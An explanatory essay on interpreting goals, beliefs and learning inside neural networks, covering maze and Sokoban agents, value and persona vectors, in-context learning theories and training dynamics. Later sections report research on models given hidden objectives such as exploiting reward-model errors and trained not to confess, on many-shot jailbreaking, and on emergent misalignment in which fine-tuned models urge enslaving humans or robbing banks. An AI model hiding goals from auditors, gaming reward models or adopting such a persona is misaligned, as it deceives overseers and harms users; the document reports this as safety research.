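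A sensible account of someone's biases is much longer. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It can also be reversed to give an account of about the same length in which the person has the opposite goals. If a man usually arrives on time but sometimes oversleeps, we would say that he wants to be punctual and sometimes fails. His behaviour also fits a man who wants to be late and systematically chooses actions that work against that goal.

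The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the sensible account very short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Someone who studies an AI only through its behaviour needs such assumptions too.

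### What internal evidence can add

Looking inside the system rules out some of these possibilities. If the delivery robot stores 0.8 in a place that only its sensors can change, and −20 in a place they never change, we can tell which pair it has. But it might store only the products, 8 and −4, which are the same for both pairs. Then there would be no fact about which probabilities and utilities it had.

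Internal evidence can also rule out a planner that ignores the reward, if changing the stored reward changes the choices. It is less useful for ruling out a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. An engineer may find a list of numbers and a rule that picks the act with the lowest one. The engineer can call the numbers penalties and the system rational, or call them rewards and the system perverse. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, even after an edit, so someone who wants to help the system get what it wants still has to assume that it chooses sensibly.

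In an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained network, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Afterwards, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy using three distances in each maze, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would.

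About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

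Setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value could also redirect it. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. In 13-by-13 mazes, a score for how readily it went to a chosen square averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

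Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edits are equally consistent with the channels holding a belief about where the cheese is. Warming a thermostat's sensor and turning down its dial both switch off the heating, though only the dial holds the goal. Similarly, an edit that changed the network's belief about the cheese's location would change where it goes without changing whatever makes it seek cheese. To find that mechanism, researchers would need an edit that left the apparent position of the cheese alone and made the network reliably prefer the corner or avoid cheese.

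### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. The network had no built-in part for predicting the effects of moves. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

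The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

To test whether the agent used these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long route to the finish. They edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for walking and 200 for pushing a box. They also compared the probes' directions with random ones.

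| Layer edited | Long walk: probe, random | Long push: probe, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6%, 33.7% | 56.2%, 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1%, 29.8% | 72.7%, 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8%, 27.8% | 80.6%, 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed another network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 store paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that the box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing the 59 path channels' memory of earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

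The network makes a plan as follows:

1. It places short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Its weights extend each segment a few squares at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They prefer straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. These values spread back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it.
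4. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to control the network. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

In training, the network lost 0.1 points for each step, and it tends to take short routes. However, its path values do not fall as paths get longer. The network takes short routes because they join up first and then suppress the alternatives, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its apparent preference for short routes therefore comes from timing, much as the tiger agent's plan graph reflected a penalty that it did not store.

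Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Researchers had debated since 2019 whether such systems would arise. The label seems fair because this network searches for plans and chooses between them. But its goal of getting boxes onto targets does not appear as a separate entry that someone could rewrite. The closest equivalent seems to be the set of weights that start positive paths at every target. Sokoban has only one objective, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's channels.

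### Values and characters in language models

Language models don't normally act on a board where a plan could be read, so Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk through text mazes one step at a time. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

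These moves could come from an attraction to keys, a false belief that there was a door, or carelessness. Arghal and colleagues used probes to read the model's internal map of ordinary mazes. The map was coarse, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that seems to pursue the goal badly may therefore be a sensible response to a wrong map, and nobody could tell this from the route alone.

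In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that tracks value, meaning how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goals. Pushing the activations towards high value made the model correct itself less, while pushing towards low value made it backtrack and explore. When training rewarded the model for using a certain word, its internal value rose after it used the word, and it acted more confidently.

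"Value" here is the estimated chance of achieving a goal, so it combines belief and goal, as the delivery robot's products do. Jiang and colleagues report that, after the later stages of its training, Qwen assigned low value to politically sensitive questions. It might have expected to answer them badly or learned to avoid them, and the axis gives the same reading in both cases.

Other researchers look for values in the everyday sense. *Value Entanglement* (2026) derives a direction for moral value by comparing 48 sentences about good actions with 48 about bad ones, and adds directions for grammatical and economic value. Objects' positions on the economic direction correlated with their retail prices at 0.77, 0.78 and 0.49 in three models. Some models mixed up the three kinds of value. But a model can represent what a watch costs without having money as a goal, so these directions may only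 be knowledge about values. *BACH-V* (2026) also tests whether such representations affect behaviour. It probes for ten values, including patriotism, curiosity and rest, then changes the activations to see whether the model behaves differently. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) sets out a way to read and shift the margin by which one value takes priority over another. This margin is closer to a utility function, which has to settle conflicts between values.

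Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, represent character traits. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, is an example. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, an automatic procedure starts from a description of the trait in words and collects activations from responses that do and do not show it. The vector is the difference between the two averages, and researchers can add it to the activations while the model runs:

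$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Developers can also measure how far the activations lie along *v* to detect changes in a model's character, for example after further training on a narrow task. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions of human personality, and combined them.

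Steering a model successfully with a persona vector shows that the direction affects behaviour, but not that the model stores a goal. A sycophantic answer could come from a goal of pleasing the user, from a belief that the user is right, or from a habit of writing agreeable text. Changing what the model believes about the user's preferences would help to separate these explanations, because only a model with the goal of pleasing the user should change its answers to match.

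### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model an objective of this kind. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the language model on documents describing errors in how reward models score answers, then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but not covered in the second stage of training. This is better evidence of a goal than any one habit would be, because the new behaviour followed from the model's beliefs about what would score well.

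Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without being told how it had been trained. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using between them sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are a small sample. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data, and a team that found the objective in the data would not have read it from the network.

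Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, confirmed this by testing, and then uncovered the hidden goal.

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to internal tools. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses.

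The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it used ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. None of the internal tools did as well. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the models. Changing the activations to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3 per cent.

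These figures reflect the investigator's skill as well as the quality of its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or saw the right evidence and drew no conclusion. Prompting also has an advantage because many of the planted behaviours are habits, such as flattery, that show up in ordinary answers. Internal tools would matter most for a model that behaved well in every test while pursuing a different goal, which AuditBench's models did not do.

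### One utility function or many tendencies

Yudkowsky, drawing on coherence theorems, expects a sufficiently advanced AI to hold something like a utility function somewhere, even if nobody can find it. Others expect a trained system to have many separate tendencies, each active only in some situations. Alexander Turner, one of the researchers in the maze study, helped develop a version of this view called shard theory. If a model has a utility function, developers have one thing to find and perhaps correct, whereas if its motives are scattered tendencies, they could correct one and leave the rest untouched.

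Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze network has "multiple context-dependent goals". A single utility function can also produce a change of destination, so that change alone doesn't show multiple goals. Suppose the corner is worth 10, the cheese is worth 8 and each step subtracts 1. If the corner is 7 steps away, the network should choose cheese 3 steps away, since 5 beats 3, but ignore cheese 9 steps away. Better evidence for multiple goals is that the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The two distances can differ greatly, for example when the cheese is just behind a wall. A utility function could still reward going after cheese that is close in a straight line, but "it goes for cheese when it sees some nearby" is a better description.

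Language models' goals also seem to depend on context. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction in chat models' activations that is linked to the helpful character they normally present. It also finds that a model can drift away from that character in some ordinary conversations, as well as when a user deliberately pushes it. If many of the model's motives belong to that character, they are not fixed across contexts.

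On present evidence, context-bound tendencies describe the trained systems examined so far better than a single stored utility function does. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems. The maze network never had to choose between cheese and corner in training, so its inconsistency did not reduce its reward. The coin agent's wrong goal largely disappeared once training separated the coin from the end of the level. Training on a wide range of long tasks might similarly remove conflicts between tendencies, because those conflicts will lower a system's score. It might also produce a larger set of tendencies that rarely conflict in the situations that training covers.

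An edit could help decide between these views. If a language model stored its utilities separately, as the tiger agent does, changing one entry should shift its decisions about code, medical advice and money in a consistent way. If its motives were context-bound, the same edit would work in some areas and fail in others. Nobody has yet found an entry in a language model that passes this test.

It is unclear how much the best-understood circuits help with this search. When Gao and colleagues announced their weight-sparse models in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" involves far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels.

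He is probably right about today's language models, though a goal can be as small as the number in the thermostat's memory. A high-level goal is hard to isolate because it affects so many decisions. Each of Gao and colleagues' circuits covers one narrow task, so a goal that mattered in every task would appear in each circuit only as one more connection to the rest of the network. To recognise it, researchers would have to compare circuits from many decisions and look for a shared part. If motives are context-bound, they may not find one.

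## Updates while a model is in use

The tiger agent updates its belief after every sound, using a rule its designer wrote. A language model can also change its behaviour during use, through in-context learning, while its weights stay fixed. For example, if a user defines an invented word in a prompt, the model can usually use it correctly a few lines later. Nobody wrote the rule for these updates, so researchers have to work out what it is.

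### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism is a pair of attention heads that complete repeated text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Velda Orrin, and "Velda" appears again a page later. The author made up the name, so the model can't have learned it in training. If each word is one token, the heads work as follows:

1. At the first "Orrin", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it. The head adds a mark to the residual stream at "Orrin" that means "the previous token was Velda".
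2. When "Velda" appears again, a head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for that mark and finds it at "Orrin".
3. The later head copies "Orrin" to the current position, which raises the probability that the model will write it next.

The second head, called the induction head, has to be in a later layer because it uses the first head's output. The same two heads work for any pair of tokens, so they act as an update rule rather than a stored fact. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying, in both small and large models.

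Ablation supports part of this claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which pretrained models had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. Turning off all their induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing no better than chance, and made a model with 3 billion perform much worse. Turning off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the models use induction heads to learn these sequences, but it doesn't show that induction heads explain every kind of in-context learning.

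In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for an induction head appearing. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

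Literal copying doesn't work when the examples in the prompt don't include the input in question. For instance, a model may be given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and have to predict what goes with 3. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can make such predictions by performing the equivalent of one step of gradient descent on the examples. The layer used linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into fractions that sum to one.

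Start with ordinary gradient descent. A tiny model predicts *y* as *wx*, with *w* = 0 at first, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w\cdot 1-2)^2+(w\cdot 2-4)^2\big]$$

At *w* = 0 the gradient is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. A step of size 0.2 therefore moves the weight from 0 to 2, and the model's answer for 3 is 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so they would need a step size of 0.4 to get the same result.)

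Linear attention can reach 6 without calculating the new weight. It scores each example by multiplying the example's input by the query, 3. It then multiplies each score by the example's output, adds the results and scales the total by 0.2:

$$0.2\,\big[(1\times 3)\times 2+(2\times 3)\times 4\big]=0.2\,(6+24)=6$$

The two methods group the same multiplications differently:

$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_{\text{query}}=\eta\sum_i (x_i\,x_{\text{query}})\,y_i$$

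This shows only that attention could work this way. To test whether trained networks do, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on thousands of random linear problems. A trained one-layer network made almost the same predictions as one gradient step. After a simple correction for scale, its weights also matched the construction.

The network and gradient descent also made the same kind of error. A fixed step size works only for inputs of a certain size. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule is still "double it", but the gradient is −40, the step moves the weight to 8, and the answer for 3 is 24 instead of 6. When the researchers used inputs outside the training range, the network and gradient descent became less accurate in the same way. As with the two cash registers, a shared error is better evidence of a shared algorithm than a shared correct answer.

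The construction only works if each example's input and output are in the same token. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer network seemed to bring each pair together, and the second seemed to perform the gradient step. The first layer's role is similar to that of the early head in the Velda Orrin example.

Deeper networks fit the account less well. They did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. The fit was also worse with ordinary attention than with linear attention. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead use a second-order method, which also considers how fast the gradient changes.

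### The prompt as evidence

On a rival account, the model has already learned many rules in training and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an example prompt in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The training text contains many biographies that give a person's name and then nationality. The examples make it likely that this pattern applies, so GPT-3 answers "Polish".

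If *c* is a possible rule, or concept, the prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model considers three rules for the number pairs and gives each a prior probability: 0.5 for "add one", 0.4 for "double it" and 0.1 for "raise two to that power". The pair (1, 2) fits all three. The pair (2, 4) rules out "add one", so the probability of "double it" rises to 0.8 and that of "raise two to that power" rises to 0.2. For the query 3, the model then gives 6 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2.

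Xie and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, a model will pick out the right concept as it sees more examples. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov processes, one for each concept, and the model must fit that text perfectly. The right concept must be among those in training and differ enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned in context. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

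*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls in-context learning "amortized" inference, meaning that the network learns a compute-intensive inference rule once, during pretraining, and reuses it for each prompt. The network doesn't need to contain a separate procedure for applying Bayes' rule.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts could both be true of the same network. Bayesian inference specifies which answer the examples justify, while gradient descent is one way to calculate an answer. In Marr's terms, the Bayesian account can hold at the computational level and the gradient-descent account at the algorithmic level. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) notes that gradient descent can approximate the best Bayesian prediction, and reports a suggestion that larger transformers come closer to it because they can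 take more steps.

The simplest versions of the accounts do make different predictions:

| Change to the number problem | One gradient step from a fixed start | Bayesian choice among the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8) | Answer for 3 rises to 24 | Answer for 3 is 6 |
| "Double it" was rarer in training | No direct effect | 6 becomes less probable |
| A third pair, (3, 8), is added | Answer for 4 is 27.2 | Answer for 4 is 16 |
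| The same examples appear in another order | No effect | No effect |

The suggestion in the second row is to vary the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares networks to two Bayesian predictors. One allows only for the tasks that appeared in training, and the other allows for the whole family they came from. A weighted mixture of the two reproduced the networks' behaviour almost perfectly throughout training. The researchers fitted the mixture to behaviour without using the networks' weights, and a network could produce the same mixture in many ways.

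*Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a low average loss does not show that a model is Bayesian. Even a claim about behaviour alone needs a stricter test, such as comparing the model's predictions with the exact Bayesian answer for each prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes tests of this kind by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026), who call them "Bayesian wind tunnels". It concludes that small transformers can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into its distance from the best Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even that predictor would have, which does not depend on the model.

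### Tests on pretrained language models

Language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, which is a problem for both simple accounts. A sum of gradients is the same in any order, and so is a product of probabilities for independent examples. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders. Its predictions varied much more across orders than when they trained it on the same items by gradient descent, even with versions of the method that can depend on order. This result is less of a problem for Xie and colleagues' full theory because it treats the prompt as one continuous text. The networks they trained were also sensitive to order.

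Shen and colleagues mainly object that von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only on regression problems, whereas language models train on ordinary text. They also note that the construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. This second objection is weaker, because the same calculation in different coordinates would not need so many zeros.

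They also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. The lists from in-context learning and gradient descent overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Training on eight news items gave only 42 per cent accuracy, while training on 512 gave 69 per cent. These results are strong evidence that a prompt does not act like ordinary training on the whole model. But the researchers could not check every part of LLaMA for a small internal model that the prompt might train, and they leave the general question open.

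Dai and colleagues had earlier found evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent. They reported that examples in a prompt changed a full language model's activations much as training did. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and added an untrained network as a control. On a measure of how attention outputs changed, the untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets, even though it can't learn in context. On a measure of attention patterns, the trained network scored higher on three of the five.

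Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently in gradient descent and in-context learning. In gradient descent, the change to a layer depends on the layers after it, because the error is calculated from the final output. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit resembled in-context learning more closely, but the similarity was still low.

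Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the rival account. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 6 of 10 tosses, and an observer started out treating every possible bias as equally likely. The observer should give heads a probability of 7/12 on the next toss. If the observer imagines that toss before predicting the one after it, the probability becomes 8/13 after an imagined head and 7/13 after an imagined tail. The average is unchanged:

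$$\tfrac{7}{12}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}+\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac{7}{13}=\tfrac{7}{12}$$

A Bayesian model's predictions should not change on average when it conditions on data it has generated itself, because those data contain no new information. This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it by having Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate further data and then predict from them. The models roughly kept the property over short runs, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. So these models, all from 2023 or earlier, were not exactly Bayesian even on simple artificial data, though they could still be approximately Bayesian over short runs.

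### Context as an implicit change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of a prompt as a change to the weights of the feed-forward layer that follows attention. Suppose attention outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 4. The context raises the result from 8 to 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12.

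For vectors, let $a$ be the attention layer's output without the context and $a_C$ its output with it. The smallest change that replaces the context is

$$W' = W+\frac{(Wa_C-Wa)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}$$

This weight change has the same rank-one form as the simplified ROME edit. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues removed the context and made such weight changes instead, along with changes to the layers' constants. The outputs matched those produced with the context to about one part in a million.

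The result is an exact identity, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. Dherin and colleagues say that the network never performs the weight update. The identity also holds for a network with random weights, so it can't explain why trained models learn from examples and untrained ones don't. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes that looks like gradient descent, but they note that any sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent.

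The change also depends on the query. If a different query makes attention pass on 1 without the context and 4 with it, the weight would have to become 16 instead of 6. So no single edit can replace a prompt exactly for every query, though the researchers found one that worked approximately across many. Their better evidence of learning is that actual training on the same examples changed the weights in a similar direction, in a test that also used linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics to more realistic transformers but leaves models trained on language for later work.

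### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply the Bayesian account to a pretrained model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that a certain character would give, such as a narcissist, and measured how often it then answered in character. They also steered it by adding a vector for the character to its activations. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer in character is

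$$\ell = b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted *b* and the remaining constants to the model's average behaviour. Suppose *b* is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. With no steering, 16 examples give log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12 per cent. The probability is 50 per cent at 36 examples and 88 per cent at 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would reduce the number of examples needed for a 50 per cent probability from 36 to 16.

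The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model would need before it adopted the character. Such predictions could help developers anticipate many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies it.

But the formula departs from simple Bayesian updating because each new example adds less to the log-odds than the one before, whereas every sound from the left adds the same 1.73 to the tiger agent's log-odds. The researchers included this discount to match earlier measurements of language models. They describe steering as a change to the prior because its effect is the same whatever the prompt. A fixed piece of extra evidence would add to the log-odds in the same way, though, so the two can't be distinguished from behaviour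 alone.

Bigelow and colleagues do not explain how the network carries out the inference. They found that steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, which suggests that those layers are the place to look. Researchers would need to find a quantity there that rises with each example as the formula predicts. They could then copy its value from a long prompt into a short one and check whether the model answers as it does after the long prompt.

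## Updates through training, and theories of them

Training gives a language model its lasting knowledge, its habits and its ability to learn from a prompt. Engineers know exactly how each training step changes the weights, because they wrote the update rule. But they usually can't predict what a set of examples will teach the model.

The one-weight model from the first section helps to explain why. One training step on the input 2 moved its weight from 1 to 1.8. The same step changed the model's answer for the input 5 from 5 to 9, although no example involved 5. In any network, a small step on a training example *z* changes the output for another input *x* by about

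$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ gives the effect of each weight on the output for *x*, and $\nabla L(z)$ gives its effect on the loss for *z*. In the one-weight model, the output for *x* changes by −0.05 × 5 × (−16) = 4. Training on one example therefore changes the output for every input that depends on the same weights.

Researchers can do this calculation for a language model too, one input and one step at a time. But training takes a huge number of steps, and each one changes the gradients for the next. The calculation also gives only the change in some token's probability, which doesn't show whether the model now believes or wants something different. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and they see complexity as the obstacle.

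### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational caused it. The effect therefore depended on both the security flaws and the apparent reason for including them.

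Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then tested the copies on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training. In every domain, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

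To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity on the test prompts had risen most, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts with instructions to play a character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained copies.

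They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the wrong answers in the new training data more probable, which lowers the loss. The same character has views on crime and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

The feature could serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although the model still passed every misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad answers for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

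Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Training on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35 per cent of answers misaligned, while strengthening a single feature in one model raised the rate to 62 per cent. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Only a fifth of the features that the researchers had picked as likely causes worked. The features that training had changed most were not the most effective, so the size of a feature's change is a poor guide to its importance.

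Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the further a test prompt was from the training prompts, the less malicious the model's answers were after the extra training. They measured distance using the model's activations before that training, and the correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. They reject the idea that the extra training simply switches the model to an evil character. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer.

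Li and colleagues also found that the direction for misalignment depends on the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical directions. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

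The two accounts are partly compatible, because a persona could become active to different degrees on different prompts. Distance predicts where the effect of the training will be strongest, but it doesn't explain why flawed answers should make a model malicious rather than careless.

The size and persistence of the effect are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment of the insecure-code model to 0.1 per cent. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) traced a similarly rapid recovery largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the recovered model misaligned again. They used a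 different model and data, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that superficial properties of the data can matter a great deal.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a general theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width, much as the ideal gas law comes from imagining an infinite number of molecules.
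3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. For example, a network's final loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the computing power.
4. Theory can separate the effects of training settings. With the right scaling, engineers can find a good step size on a small network and use it on a much larger one.
5. Different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

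One of the simple laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, its curvature is *h*, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies *w* by $1-\eta h$. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5, so *w* changes sign and grows in size. This happens whenever *h* is greater than $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. In ordinary networks trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Simon and colleagues describe theoretical work that explains why it stops rising, but they say nobody has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

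Sharpness and loss summarise a whole network, and learning mechanics mainly aims to predict such aggregates. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show whether the model had learned to flatter its users. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own, and they propose pairing it with mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology.

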